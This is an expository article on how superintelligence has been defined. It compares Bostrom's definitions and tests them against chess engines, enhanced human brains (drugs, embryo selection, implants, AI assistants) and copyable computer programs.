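# Definitions of superintelligence: enhanced brain, program or machine

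## What the word means and what a definition of it must settle

Superintelligence is an intellect far beyond that of humans. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, is superintelligence in a system that people have built. Most current writing concerns ASI, but the broader term also covers a human being with a brain that technology has improved enough. Writers agree on this rough idea but disagree about nearly all the details, including what sort of thing could be superintelligent, which humans it would have to beat, at which tasks, and by how much. Under the loosest definition, superintelligence arguably arrived with the chess computers of the 1990s. A strict definition could exclude a machine that out-thought every living scientist but lacked social skills.

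### Intelligence, narrow AI and AGI

Nobody has settled what intelligence is. The computer scientist Shane Legg defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. In their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig sorted definitions of AI by whether the machine should think well or act well, and by whether "well" means like a human or like an ideally rational agent. A definition of superintelligence can partly avoid this dispute by saying only that a superintelligence has much more intelligence than humans, whatever intelligence is. But comparing the two requires choosing tasks, and that choice depends on what one thinks intelligence is. Someone who thinks it is skill at reaching goals, for example, will see little reason to test for wisdom.

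Narrow AI does one kind of job. In *Superintelligence*, the book that did most to spread the term "superintelligence", Bostrom (2014) gave the examples of hearing aids that filter out noise, route-finders and spam filters. He judged that essentially all the AI then in use was narrow. That stopped being true in the 2020s, when large language models, each of which can do many kinds of task, came into wide use. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks.

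"About as capable as a human being" can mean several things. One survey that Bostrom reported set the bar at performing most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The *Superintelligence Reading Group* notes point out that such phrases leave open whether the machine must match a person at any price or at a person's wage, whether it must do everything people are paid to do or only mental work, and whether mental work includes daydreaming. Replacing people in their jobs is not an adequate test, because almost everyone once worked on farms, and by that standard farm machinery reached human level long ago. The notes also say that a machine at least as good as a human at every mental skill would, in practice, be far better at many of them. A system that only just qualified as AGI on that demanding reading might therefore already look superhuman, so AGI and ASI are less distinct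 than the separate terms suggest.

### How the word came into use

The word "superintelligence" is older than the computer. Nerlich (2024), in *Superintelligence*, a blog post that shares its title with Bostrom's book, traced the word through the Oxford English Dictionary. It referred to God in 1822, to paranormal insight by 1839, and to great intellectual power of an earthly kind from about 1876. The writer Ted Chiang, in a passage reprinted by the blog (Roughly) Daily, described J. D. Beresford's novel *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), whose prodigy is a human child, as generally considered the first fictional treatment of superhuman intelligence. Wilks (2019) traced the idea of a superintelligent machine to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, and to the "ultraintelligent machine" that the mathematician I. J. Good described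 in 1965. In 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote of "superhuman" intelligence. The word "superintelligence" itself stayed rare, and the earliest use Nerlich found in English-language news was in a 1977 article about *Michaelmas*, a novel by Algis Budrys in which a newsman secretly steers world events with the help of a self-aware AI.

The modern sense of the word developed on the mailing lists of transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to extend human abilities beyond their natural limits. In August 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom posted an answer to the question "What is superintelligence?" on one of these, the Extropians list. Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, remarked that transhumanists tend to want to become superintelligences themselves, which may be part of why he worded his definitions to avoid favouring machines over people. His 2014 book brought the word to a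 general audience, and The New Yorker reported that it had become a best-seller (*The Philosopher of Doomsday*, 2015). Nerlich found that news coverage increased around the time of the book and rose almost vertically around 2022, which she attributed to the release of ChatGPT. By the autumn of 2026, leading AI companies were describing superintelligence as their goal (Zinner, 2026, *What Does It Mean to Be Super?*), and the US government had made "Super Intelligence" its preferred term for AI in general (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

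### Bostrom's definition of 1998

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) contains the definition that later writers repeat most. The paper, which argues that superhuman AI could arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century, defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom gave social skills, general wisdom and scientific creativity as examples of what those fields include. By 2024 people were using the definition without attribution, and Nerlich found it in a newspaper item that did not name its author. Some sources date it to 1997, including the community wiki of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and rationality. A draft dated 10 December of that year supports the earlier date, since it already contains the definition (Bostrom, 1997).

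The definition has five parts, and each settles a different question.

- The bearer is the thing said to be superintelligent. Here it is "an intellect".
- The comparison class is the set of humans whom the bearer must surpass. Here it is "the best human brains", so outdoing a typical person, or even nearly everyone, is not enough.
- The scope is the range of fields over which the comparison runs: "practically every field".
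- The margin is how far ahead the bearer must be. "Much smarter" is all Bostrom offered, with no number attached.
- The named abilities are creativity, wisdom and social skills. Listing them blocks an easy way out, in which someone counts only the calculating sort of work as intellectual and then declares the test passed.

Bostrom left almost entirely open what form a superintelligence could take. He wrote that it could run on a digital computer or a group of networked computers, or consist of cultured brain tissue. He also left open whether it would be conscious, so a system with no inner experience would count if it performed well enough.

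He did, however, rule out companies and the scientific community, even though they do things that no individual could. He said they are not superintelligences because they are not intellects and because in many fields they do much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The 1997 draft lacks both this passage and the one on consciousness, so he evidently came to think that the definition needed them. Without the passage on companies, a reader could take a sufficiently productive corporation for an intellect and conclude that superintelligence had existed for centuries.

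### What a chess program lacks

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world chess champion. If a program can be an intellect, Deep Blue satisfies the comparison class, because Kasparov was the best human chess player. Later engines also satisfy the margin. In November 2020 the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top grandmasters, while playing two pawns down, according to the online essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*.

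Bostrom's definition excludes these programs because their scope is too narrow. The computer scientist Drew McDermott noted in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) that the machine could win a game of chess but could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. McDermott took breadth to be the essence of intelligence, but he was impatient with commentators who said Deep Blue had no intelligence at all because it merely searched through millions of moves. A chess program also lacks the three abilities Bostrom names, but this is also a failure of scope, since he lists them after the word "including" as examples of fields the scope must cover.

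A definition of superintelligence has to require breadth explicitly, because chess showed that a machine can excel in one hard field without having general ability. This was not always obvious. Bostrom's book quotes experts of the late 1950s who thought that whoever built a successful chess machine would have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Good himself wrote in 1976 that a program of grandmaster strength would bring the world "within an ace" of machine ultra-intelligence. They reasoned, reasonably at the time, that great chess seemed to require abstract concepts, flexible plans and perhaps a model of the opponent's mind, and that a machine with all of these could do much else. But a special-purpose search algorithm on fast hardware turned out to be enough.

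Under Merriam-Webster's definition, a *superintelligence* can surpass humans either in general or only "in some particular measure of intelligence". If skill at chess is such a measure, Deep Blue qualifies. Bostrom also allowed restricted uses of the term, such as "engineering superintelligence", as long as the restriction was explicit.

The Stockfish essay argues that even a top chess engine is not a chess superintelligence, which shows that scope causes trouble even within a single field. The essay describes a position in which White has extra pieces that can accomplish nothing, while Black can keep moving the king around for the rest of the game. A human sees that this is a draw, but Stockfish, a leading engine, scores the position as clearly winning for White and corrects its score only as the moves are played. Bostrom's "practically every" presumably allows a few lapses of this kind,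 but he did not specify how many or how bad.

### The wording of 2014

In his book Bostrom rewrote the definition. A superintelligence was now any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans", and the range of the comparison was "virtually all domains of interest". Set side by side, the two versions look like this:

| Part | 1998 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer | "an intellect" | "any intellect" |
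| Comparison class | "the best human brains" | "humans" |
| Scope | "practically every field" | "virtually all domains of interest" |
| Margin | "much smarter" | "greatly exceeds" |
| Named abilities | scientific creativity, general wisdom, social skills | none |

The obvious change is that the phrase about domains of interest has replaced the three named abilities, so a system no longer has to show wisdom or social skill unless somebody counts those among the domains that matter. Bostrom did not specify whose interest decides. An engineer and a diplomat would list different domains, and both could apply the 2014 wording correctly yet reach different verdicts on the same machine. Wisdom is the most telling omission, because Bostrom argued in the same book that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

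The new definition's wording is also less specific about the comparison class, since "humans" could mean typical humans, the best ones, or all of them working together. Bostrom probably did not intend to lower the standard. In an endnote he wrote that the new definition resembled his earlier ones and was very similar to Good's, which required a machine to surpass any man "however clever". He also called the definition tentative. According to the *Superintelligence Reading Group* notes, it is vague but would be clarified later in the book.

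Bostrom did not change his position on what the intellect is made of. He again declined to specify how a superintelligence would work and set consciousness aside. This time he explained that whether a superintelligence has experiences might matter greatly for moral questions, but his book was about how superintelligence could come about and what would follow from it.

### Four cases

The parts of a definition are easiest to judge by applying them to particular candidates for superintelligence. Four candidates are useful tests because each makes a different part of the wording hard to apply.

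A person with a brain implant, a device that exchanges signals directly between the brain and a computer, could qualify under Bostrom's mailing-list answer, which allowed for a "human brain augmented with extra circuitry". As the circuitry does more of the thinking, it eventually becomes odd to credit the person with the result, but neither of Bostrom's definitions specifies when. Someone with an implant also still has a human brain, so if implants became common, "the best human brains" would include the enhanced ones, and the standard for superintelligence would rise as implants improved.

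An emulated brain is a program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain in enough detail to behave as that brain does. If it ran a thousand times faster than the original, it would get through nearly three years of thought in a day. Would it be "much smarter" than the best human brains if the person it copied was of average ability? Bostrom called this weak superintelligence and kept "strong" for an intellect that is better in quality as well as faster. He wrote that no amount of speeding up would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human one, but conceded that the line between weak and strong might not be clear-cut. The terms have since been used without reference to speed. On the LessWrong wiki, "weak" describes superintelligence developed from humans, by emulation or otherwise, and "strong" describes an architecture unlike the human brain's.

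A large research institute knows more and discovers more than any individual, but Bostrom's ruling on companies would exclude it. The weaker of his two reasons is that organisations cannot keep up with a live conversation. This is partly an objection about speed, and organisations can be quick when they have prepared. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes, gives the example of the retailer Target, where an employee will stop someone walking off with chewing gum as fast as an individual would protect their own. Target does no new thinking at that moment, however. It did the thinking over months or years, when it set up the procedures and incentives that put the employee there. Bostrom's other reason is that an institute is not an intellect at all, which is a little hard to reconcile with his willingness to count a group of networked computers as one.

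The last candidate is a frontier model of late 2026, meaning one of the most capable AI models at that date. Unlike Deep Blue, which was disqualified for being narrow, it can write software, discuss a legal problem and help with scientific research. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the AI company Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year before, mostly because AI agents were helping to do the research. A frontier model is hard to classify because it is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. The verdict can depend heavily on which tasks one picks. ADM+S Centre's *What is AI superintelligence?* gives the example of the image generator DALL-E, an older and simpler system. It belongs near the top of a scale of ability if the test is making pictures that 99% of people could not draw or paint, and near the bottom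 if the test is avoiding mutant hands and impossible objects, which no human artist would produce by mistake.

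## The enhanced human brain

A chess program outperforms humans by the margin that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires, but only at chess. A human brain can already talk, plan and make friends as well as play chess, so the difficulty would be enhancing it enough to put it far ahead of everyone else's. The proposed methods include drugs, genetic selection, implants and ordinary computers. They differ a good deal in how far ahead they could plausibly put someone, and in whether the resulting intelligence would still be a brain.

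### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

The oldest technical account is *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956) by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines). Ashby observed that IQ tests find few people above 150 and nobody above 200. He thought that waiting for a genius to solve society's problems was as misguided as it would have been for the Romans to breed stronger slaves when they needed more physical power, which engines eventually supplied. By Ashby's figures, a workman's muscles provide about a tenth of a horsepower and his machines a thousand, a ratio of 10,000. An intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million.

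Ashby concluded that solving a problem means selecting appropriately, that is, picking a right answer out of all the possible ones, and that intelligence tests score the same ability. He did not try to settle what intelligence really is. People want answers to their problems, he wrote, and answers are easy to produce. A child who doodles for long enough will eventually write cos²x + sin²x = 1, but he is not a mathematician, because he will just as readily write that the sum equals 2. Learning mathematics makes him produce less, since he stops writing down the wrong versions.

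Selection can be measured in bits. Picking one of N equally likely items takes log₂ N bits, so each bit halves the number of candidates. In Ashby's example, he wants to telephone a plumber and knows two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. Ashby called this amplification because his small selection led to a much larger one.

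Ashby expected critics to object that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. He answered that the designer need only choose what does the selecting, as a gardener chooses a sieve and lets it separate the stones from the soil. His own demonstration machine, the Homeostat, worked through settings drawn from a table of random numbers, about 300,000 combinations in all, until its four needles came to rest at their central positions. Ashby had not worked out beforehand which combinations would bring them there.

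Suppose a device generates and tests a million candidate solutions for every one a person could test. The device selects from a set a million times larger, which adds about 20 bits (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9), whether the person is slow or fast. Someone who could find the right answer among a thousand possibilities (10 bits) could find it among a billion (30 bits) with the device.

How much 20 bits helps depends on the problem. The child's equation has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50 characters, there are about 2⁷³ possible strings. A person checking one a second would need roughly 390 trillion years to check them all, or 390 million years with the device. Ashby gave a more extreme case, a problem with a thousand components that can each take a hundred values. Testing one combination a second would take about 10¹⁹⁹³ years, and testing a million every microsecond would reduce this to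 about 10¹⁹⁸¹ years, which he called practically no change. But if the components can be settled one at a time, only 100,000 tests are necessary, which take a little over a day at one a second. Much of what makes someone good at hard problems must therefore be seeing how to break them up, which a count of candidates per second does not measure.

The measure leaves out other things that most people would expect of a superintelligence. It depends on somebody being able to recognise a right answer. In Ashby's example of a machine for solving social problems, people first had to choose the targets, such as fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. Choosing bad targets would be a failure of wisdom, but the number of bits would be just as high. *Intelligence*, an entry in the cybernetics reference work Principia Cybernetica Web, argues that intelligence also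 includes the creative part, drawing the distinctions that create the options, whereas Ashby dealt mostly with choosing among existing options. Bits also do not measure breadth, so a chess engine could score very highly.

Ashby's amplifier is also not an enhanced brain, because it is a separate machine and switching it on does not make its designer more intelligent.

### Computers as partners

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who became an influential figure in computing, wanted people to stay involved by working in partnership with computers. People would set the goals, think of hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) compares this partnership to the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other.

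Licklider had a concrete reason to think that this would help. In 1957 he kept a record of what he did during his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once, he needed to compare six experiments on how background noise affects the intelligibility of speech. No two had used the same measure of noise, so he spent several hours converting the data into comparable form and then a few seconds seeing the answer. Licklider was the only subject, and he admitted that he might not be typical. If the figure is right and a computer could do all of the 85% instantly, he would get through a little under seven times as much work, because the remaining 15% would still take as long. That would probably let him attempt problems he had avoided because of the drudgery, but it would not by itself improve his insights.

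Licklider was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He proposed human-computer symbiosis for the interim, which he guessed could last ten years or five hundred.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, went further in specifying what becomes more intelligent. He at first rejected Ashby's term "intelligence amplifier" because he did not hope to make people themselves more intelligent. He accepted it after deciding that intelligence comes from how parts work together, since no single transistor or nerve cell is intelligent. By that reasoning, a trained person with language, methods and tools forms a system that can be more intelligent than the person unaided. Engelbart stated explicitly that the amplified intelligence belongs to this whole system and that native human intelligence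 does not change.

Engelbart also thought that tools change how people think, and tested this by making a tool worse. His group tied a pencil to a brick and found that writing with it was slower, produced larger letters and tired the hand. He suggested that a civilisation with only brick-pencils would have kept different records and attempted less careful argument, even with brains as good as ours.

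A definition that compares a candidate with "the best human brains" is hard to apply if tools count as part of the candidate, because the result depends on whether the humans get tools too. A mathematician with pencil and paper is much better at long calculations than one without, but nobody would call her superintelligent for that reason. The sensible reading is that the comparison humans may use whatever is ordinary at the time, so the standard would rise as everyday tools improve, just as it would if implants became common.

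### Drugs and embryo selection

In a 1998 mailing-list answer, Bostrom accepted a brain with "extra circuitry" as a possible superintelligence and listed ways transhumanists hoped to become superintelligent. They included drugs, mental techniques, wearable computers and software agents, with brain implants to follow later. He gave uploading, which replaces the brain with a program, as an alternative. In his 2014 book, he expected fewer of these methods to greatly increase intelligence.

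Bostrom judged the effects of existing "smart drugs" to be variable, marginal and generally dubious. He expected better ones, but thought it implausible that adding a chemical to a healthy adult brain could dramatically raise intelligence. How well a brain works depends on a delicate balance of many factors, and some of the most important act before birth. There is also an evolutionary argument, presumably that if a small chemical change could make people much cleverer without serious drawbacks, it would probably have evolved already. A drug that helps someone concentrate through the afternoon may well be worth taking, but it would not come close to making them "much smarter than the best human brains".

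Genetic selection is more promising, at least in theory. In embryo selection, a clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation, reads their DNA and computes a polygenic score for each, a prediction that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents choose the embryo with the best score. Shulman and Bostrom (2014) concluded in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* that the practice was likely to have significant but not drastic effects over fifty years. Their estimates of the gain, which also appear in Bostrom's book, assume complete knowledge of the common variants that have additive effects on intelligence.

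Real scores are much less informative. Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, used simulations and real genetic data to estimate that the top-scoring embryo would exceed the average one by about 2.5 IQ points with the technology of the time. Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work* gives their results by number of embryos. A later blog post, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, deliberately assumed the best predictor that this kind of genetic study could yield, so its figure is an upper bound.

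| Source | Embryos to choose from | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | 2 | 4.2 |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 10 | 11.5 |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 100 | 18.8 |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Karavani and colleagues | 5 | 2.5 |
| Karavani and colleagues | 10 | 3 |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* | 10 | 6 |

A simple formula explains most of the table. The expected gain is roughly the spread (standard deviation) of the embryos' predicted scores multiplied by how many standard deviations above average the best embryo is likely to be. For a bell curve, the second number is 0.56 with two embryos, 1.54 with ten, 2.51 with a hundred and 3.24 with a thousand. It rises slowly, so choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain. Shulman and Bostrom's figures all fit a spread of about 7.5 IQ points. The ten-embryo figure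 from Karavani and colleagues implies a spread of about 2, because a poor predictor gives embryos similar scores even when they differ. Better predictors would therefore help more than extra embryos, as Karavani and colleagues also found.

*Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tested a new polygenic score for cognitive ability by comparing siblings, an appropriate test because embryos from the same parents are siblings. It reported evidence that the score picks up direct genetic effects. Companies already offer such predictions, although the science is unsettled. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the company's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, and several organisations question its accuracy. If that figure is the gap between the highest and lowest predictions, the gain over an average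 embryo would be about half as much. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, warned that substantial clinical uncertainty remains, and the review *Foretelling the Future* notes that most of the data come from modelling rather than from children who were born.

Even the most optimistic figure for a single round of embryo selection falls far short of superintelligence. If two parents of average ability used a perfect genetic score to pick the best of a thousand embryos, they could expect a child with an IQ of about 124, a level that roughly one person in twenty already reaches.

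Larger gains would require repeating the selection over generations. Bostrom describes iterated embryo selection, in which technicians would turn stem cells from the chosen embryos into eggs and sperm, cross those to make new embryos, and select again. Each cycle might take six months or less, so ten generations could take only a few years. Scientists had produced fertile mice from stem-cell eggs and sperm, but human use still faced serious obstacles. Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos in each of ten generations would add somewhat less than 130 IQ points. He thought the resulting people might on average be as intelligent as the most intelligent person who has ever lived, or somewhat more so, which would qualify as "at least weak forms of superintelligence".

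This is the strongest biological case, though it depends on a long extrapolation. Geneticists estimate the effects of variants in people within the normal range, and nobody knows whether those effects would keep adding up in a genome unlike any that has existed. Bostrom allowed for diminishing returns but could only guess at their size. The children would also need at least twenty years to grow up. Bostrom expected genetic enhancement to have no significant impact before the middle of the century, and thought machine intelligence would probably arrive first.

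### Brain implants

Brain implants, or brain–computer interfaces, could enhance people who are already adults. They also seem to offer a computer's memory and arithmetic while preserving human judgement. Bostrom nevertheless considered them an unlikely source of superintelligence.

Part of Bostrom's reason was medical. Implanting electrodes in the brain risks infection and bleeding, and in one study of Parkinson's patients, those with implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, attention and memory. Someone with a severe disability may accept these risks, but a healthy person would want a large benefit in return, and can get most of the benefits without surgery by looking at a screen. Bostrom pointed out that the retina already transmits nearly 10 million bits a second, which the visual cortex interprets. The slow step is understanding the information. Speeding that up would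 mean upgrading almost the whole brain, and a device that could do so would itself be an artificial general intelligence, which he wrote might as well be housed outside the skull.

One can object that the retina only deals with input. People output information much more slowly, by talking and typing, so an implant might be more useful for output. Reading signals out of the brain is also easier than writing them in, as the enhancement researcher Anders Sandberg said in IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A*. When Bostrom was writing, paralysed patients could spell out a few words a minute with an implant. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett et al., 2023) describes an implant that decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute from a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly. *Inner speech in motor cortex* (Kunz et al., 2025) reports decoding sentences that participants only imagined saying,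 with up to 74% accuracy.

These results are remarkable for people who have lost their speech, but ordinary conversation runs at around 160 words a minute, so neither device would let a healthy person communicate faster than by talking. Bostrom had anticipated an implant that picks up inner speech, and he remarked that it would give a healthy user roughly what a microphone and speech-recognition software already provide. Sandberg similarly said that an implant that supplies information has to be a lot better than a smartphone, and he thought people might sooner accept electrodes that controlled their weight.

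Memory implants are a better candidate, because they act on thinking itself. Bostrom discussed an experiment in which a chip learned to recognise the firing patterns for two memories in a rat's hippocampus ("left lever" and "right lever") and could strengthen them, so that the rat did better on a simple memory task than it normally would. Hampson and colleagues later tried a related method in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted in their brains for medical reasons, and in 2018 reported that performance on memory tasks improved by about a third. So enhancement beyond a subject's normal level is possible in at least one narrow respect. But the patients had a brain disorder that often damages memory, so it is unclear how much a healthy person would gain. Bostrom also asked whether the rats' improvement had a hidden drawback, such as making it harder to unlearn an association,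 and whether a subject who could use pen and paper would benefit at all.

A better memory for levers or lists also falls far short of much better thinking in practically every field. These experiments don't rule out a future implant that achieves it. But if Bostrom is right about the bottleneck, such an implant would have to do much of the thinking itself, which again raises the problem of who or what to credit.

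### A person with an AI assistant

The same problem arises with enhancements that don't require surgery. Bostrom's 1998 list of ways to augment "biological brains" included wearable computers and software agents, and in a 2009 essay he wrote that notepads and spreadsheets boost "our effective intelligence". If a notepad can enhance a brain, an AI assistant presumably can too. Anyone who opened a superintelligent program on a phone would then become a superintelligence.

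*The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, gives the best-known argument for counting tools as part of the mind. It imagines Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, just as another visitor, Inga, recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argued that a process that would count as thinking if it happened inside the head should also count when part of it happens outside. Otto's notebook qualifies, though an ordinary library book would not, because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically, and perhaps also because he consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down.

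In *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008), Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied that a close connection between a mind and an object does not make the object part of the mind. On their view, Otto's notebook may cause him to have thoughts, but it does not think, because the marks in it have meaning only to a reader.

An AI assistant is much harder to dismiss as inert than a notebook, because it works out answers itself, but that also makes it a worse candidate for being part of the user. Otto's notebook contains what Otto once thought, while an assistant routinely produces conclusions that its user has never considered and may not understand. Repeating those conclusions does not give the user the assistant's expertise, just as repeating a physicist's answer does not make someone a physicist. A sensible user also checks the assistant's answers rather than trusting them automatically.

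In 2017 the researchers Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen distinguished tools that take over a piece of thinking, as a calculator does, from tools that give people new ways to think, as a spreadsheet does. When a tool of the first kind is taken away, the person loses the ability it provided. But somebody who has spent years with a good tool of the second kind may reason differently even when it is switched off, and it seems fair to call that person's brain enhanced.

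There is also an empirical test, which compares the person and the program working together with each working alone. If the pair does much better than either, the partnership has an ability that neither member has, as Licklider hoped and Engelbart's theory would predict. If the program alone does as well as the pair, the program is the superintelligence and the person only uses it.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but somewhat worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to do worse than the better of the two on decisions, such as judging whether an image is fake, and better on tasks that involved creating something. When people were better than the AI, adding the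 AI helped, but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse. This is probably because people who are less accurate than a program are also bad at telling when to overrule it.

The experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used AI systems far weaker than those of late 2026. This probably strengthens the discouraging half of the result, because the AI is now the better partner on many more tasks. A similar change happened earlier in chess. For some years after Deep Blue, a competent player with a laptop could beat both the best humans and much more powerful computers, and enthusiasts for brain implants cited this as evidence that hybrids would win. As engines improved, the human contributed less and less.

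A partnership between people and programs could still be superintelligent even if none of its members were. For a time, programs might be superhuman at most things while people still supplied something essential, perhaps by choosing the problems. Engelbart's view that the intelligence belongs to the whole system seems right for that period. But "enhanced human brain" would be a misleading name for such a system, because the brain would be one component and quite possibly the least improved one.

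### Pearce's case for conscious minds

The philosopher David Pearce has argued that the kind of performance that programs excel at is only a fraction of intelligence. He calls the complete version "full-spectrum superintelligence" and provisionally lists six requirements for it. Pearce thinks faster computers will clearly improve one of these, the mathematical, linguistic and rule-following ability that IQ tests score, but he is much less sure that they will improve the other five.

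The most basic of these is binding. A person looking at a red ball rolling past has a single experience of it, although different parts of the brain handle its colour, shape and movement. Brain damage can break this unity, leaving some patients unable to see a whole scene at once or to perceive motion. Pearce holds that an intelligent agent needs this kind of unified model of the world, and also a self, at least a fleeting one, to which the intelligence can belong. Without that, he says, there is only a collection of algorithms and nothing that is intelligent. He says the agent must also be able to understand what other minds think and want, tell important problems from trivial ones, and reason and solve problems in many states of consciousness, including dreams, psychedelic states and kinds of experience no human has yet had.

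If Pearce is right, an enhanced brain has a large advantage over any program that lacks conscious experience. The brain is already conscious, so it only needs to get better at things it can do to some degree now.

The standard definitions do not give the enhanced brain this advantage, because they leave open whether a superintelligence is conscious. It also seems that a system could satisfy several of Pearce's requirements just by performing well. If a program predicted what people believe and want far better than any human could, it would count as socially skilled under Bostrom's definition whether or not it felt anything. Pearce's argument about binding is partly a claim about mechanism, that agency requires unified experience. A machine that dealt competently with an unfamiliar world but had no conscious experience would refute this claim.

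The requirement about states of consciousness is harder to answer in this way. Exploring a new kind of experience does seem to require having it, so an unconscious system would fail this requirement however good it was at everything else. Whether that should disqualify it as a superintelligence depends on whether exploring experience is one of the fields in "practically every field". Pearce considers it among the most important. Someone who wants "superintelligence" to mean a system that can outdo every scientist and strategist will probably treat it as one of the few gaps the definition allows.

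## The computer program

People routinely move a program's abilities from one computer to another, though nobody can move one person's abilities into another person's brain. A laptop running a chess engine can play chess until the engine closes, and a second laptop can play too if the owner copies the engine to it. Calling a program superintelligent, rather than the computer running it, implies that intelligence in general depends on which program is running, and that any powerful enough computer can run it.

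### Moving, copying and pausing

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) attributes this property, called substrate independence, to the fact that people have the full description of an AI system, namely its code. A large language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training, and engineers can copy every one of them without knowing what most of them do. A complete copy is enough to run the system somewhere else, and nobody has anything like it for a human brain.

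A copy of a program can include its memory as well as its code. An operator can stop a program halfway through a proof, store it for a year and restart it on a different computer, where it will continue from the same line. The operator can also start two copies from the stored version, and both will have the same history.

Whether a program becomes more intelligent when it runs on a faster computer depends on the definition of intelligence. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) assumed that it does not, so a program is exactly as intelligent on a slow computer as on a fast one, even if the slow one needs a century to answer each question. Anyone who disagrees has to include a time limit in the definition, and whether a program qualifies as superintelligent then also depends on the computer running it. For example, Genewein and colleagues want an ASI to finish its work perhaps ten times sooner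 than the large groups of experts it must outperform, so the same program could be an ASI in a data centre but not on an old desktop.

### Advantages of the program and advantages of the hardware

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, but they don't separate those that come from the program from those that come from the hardware. One rough way to tell them apart is to imagine moving the program to an old, slow computer with just enough storage to hold it. Any advantage that would disappear comes from the hardware.

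| Advantage | What it allows | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds | Hardware |
| Internal processing speed | Thinking faster, or along many lines at once | Hardware, if the program can use it |
| Working memory and memorisation | Keeping far more in mind than a person can, and memorising large parts of the internet | Both: the hardware provides the room, and the program's design limits how much of it is usable |
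| Substrate independence | Moving to a better computer, perhaps while running | Program |
| Lossless replication | Making backups and exact copies, memories included | Program |
| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | Learning from what other copies have done | Both: the copies must be alike, and the connection between them fast |

Sharing experience is the advantage least like anything people can do. Copies of one model can average the changes that each would make to its weights after a lesson, and all of them can then apply that average. It is as if each pupil in a class attended a different lecture and everyone remembered all of them. Sharing has limits, because a record of someone else's actions does not always contain enough information to learn how to act oneself.

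Genewein and colleagues say that all six advantages grow with more computing power. This is plainly true of speed and memory. For replication, more computing power increases the number of copies that can be run, but it can't make the copies more accurate because they are already exact.

One of the hardware advantages, fast communication, may also make for a worse program. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence has argued that people form deep abstractions because they can only communicate slowly, and so must compress what they know. A machine that can transmit everything has less need to work out what matters. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions to some degree, but are unsure whether this is enough.

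None of the six makes a program good at anything in particular. A bad chess program with exact backups is still bad at chess.

### Chalmers's AI, AI+ and AI++

Programs have a further advantage, which is that people can edit them, and a capable enough program could do the editing itself. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers turned this into a formal argument with three levels:

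- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is far beyond that. Chalmers suggests at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

The mouse comparison is more vivid than Bostrom's "much smarter", but there is no agreed scale for measuring the distance between a mouse and Einstein. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk, complained in an article for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that Chalmers would not define the three terms, although the published paper does. The paper also fixes the human baseline at current standards, so the threshold doesn't rise if brain implants become common, and it counts people with implants as artificial.

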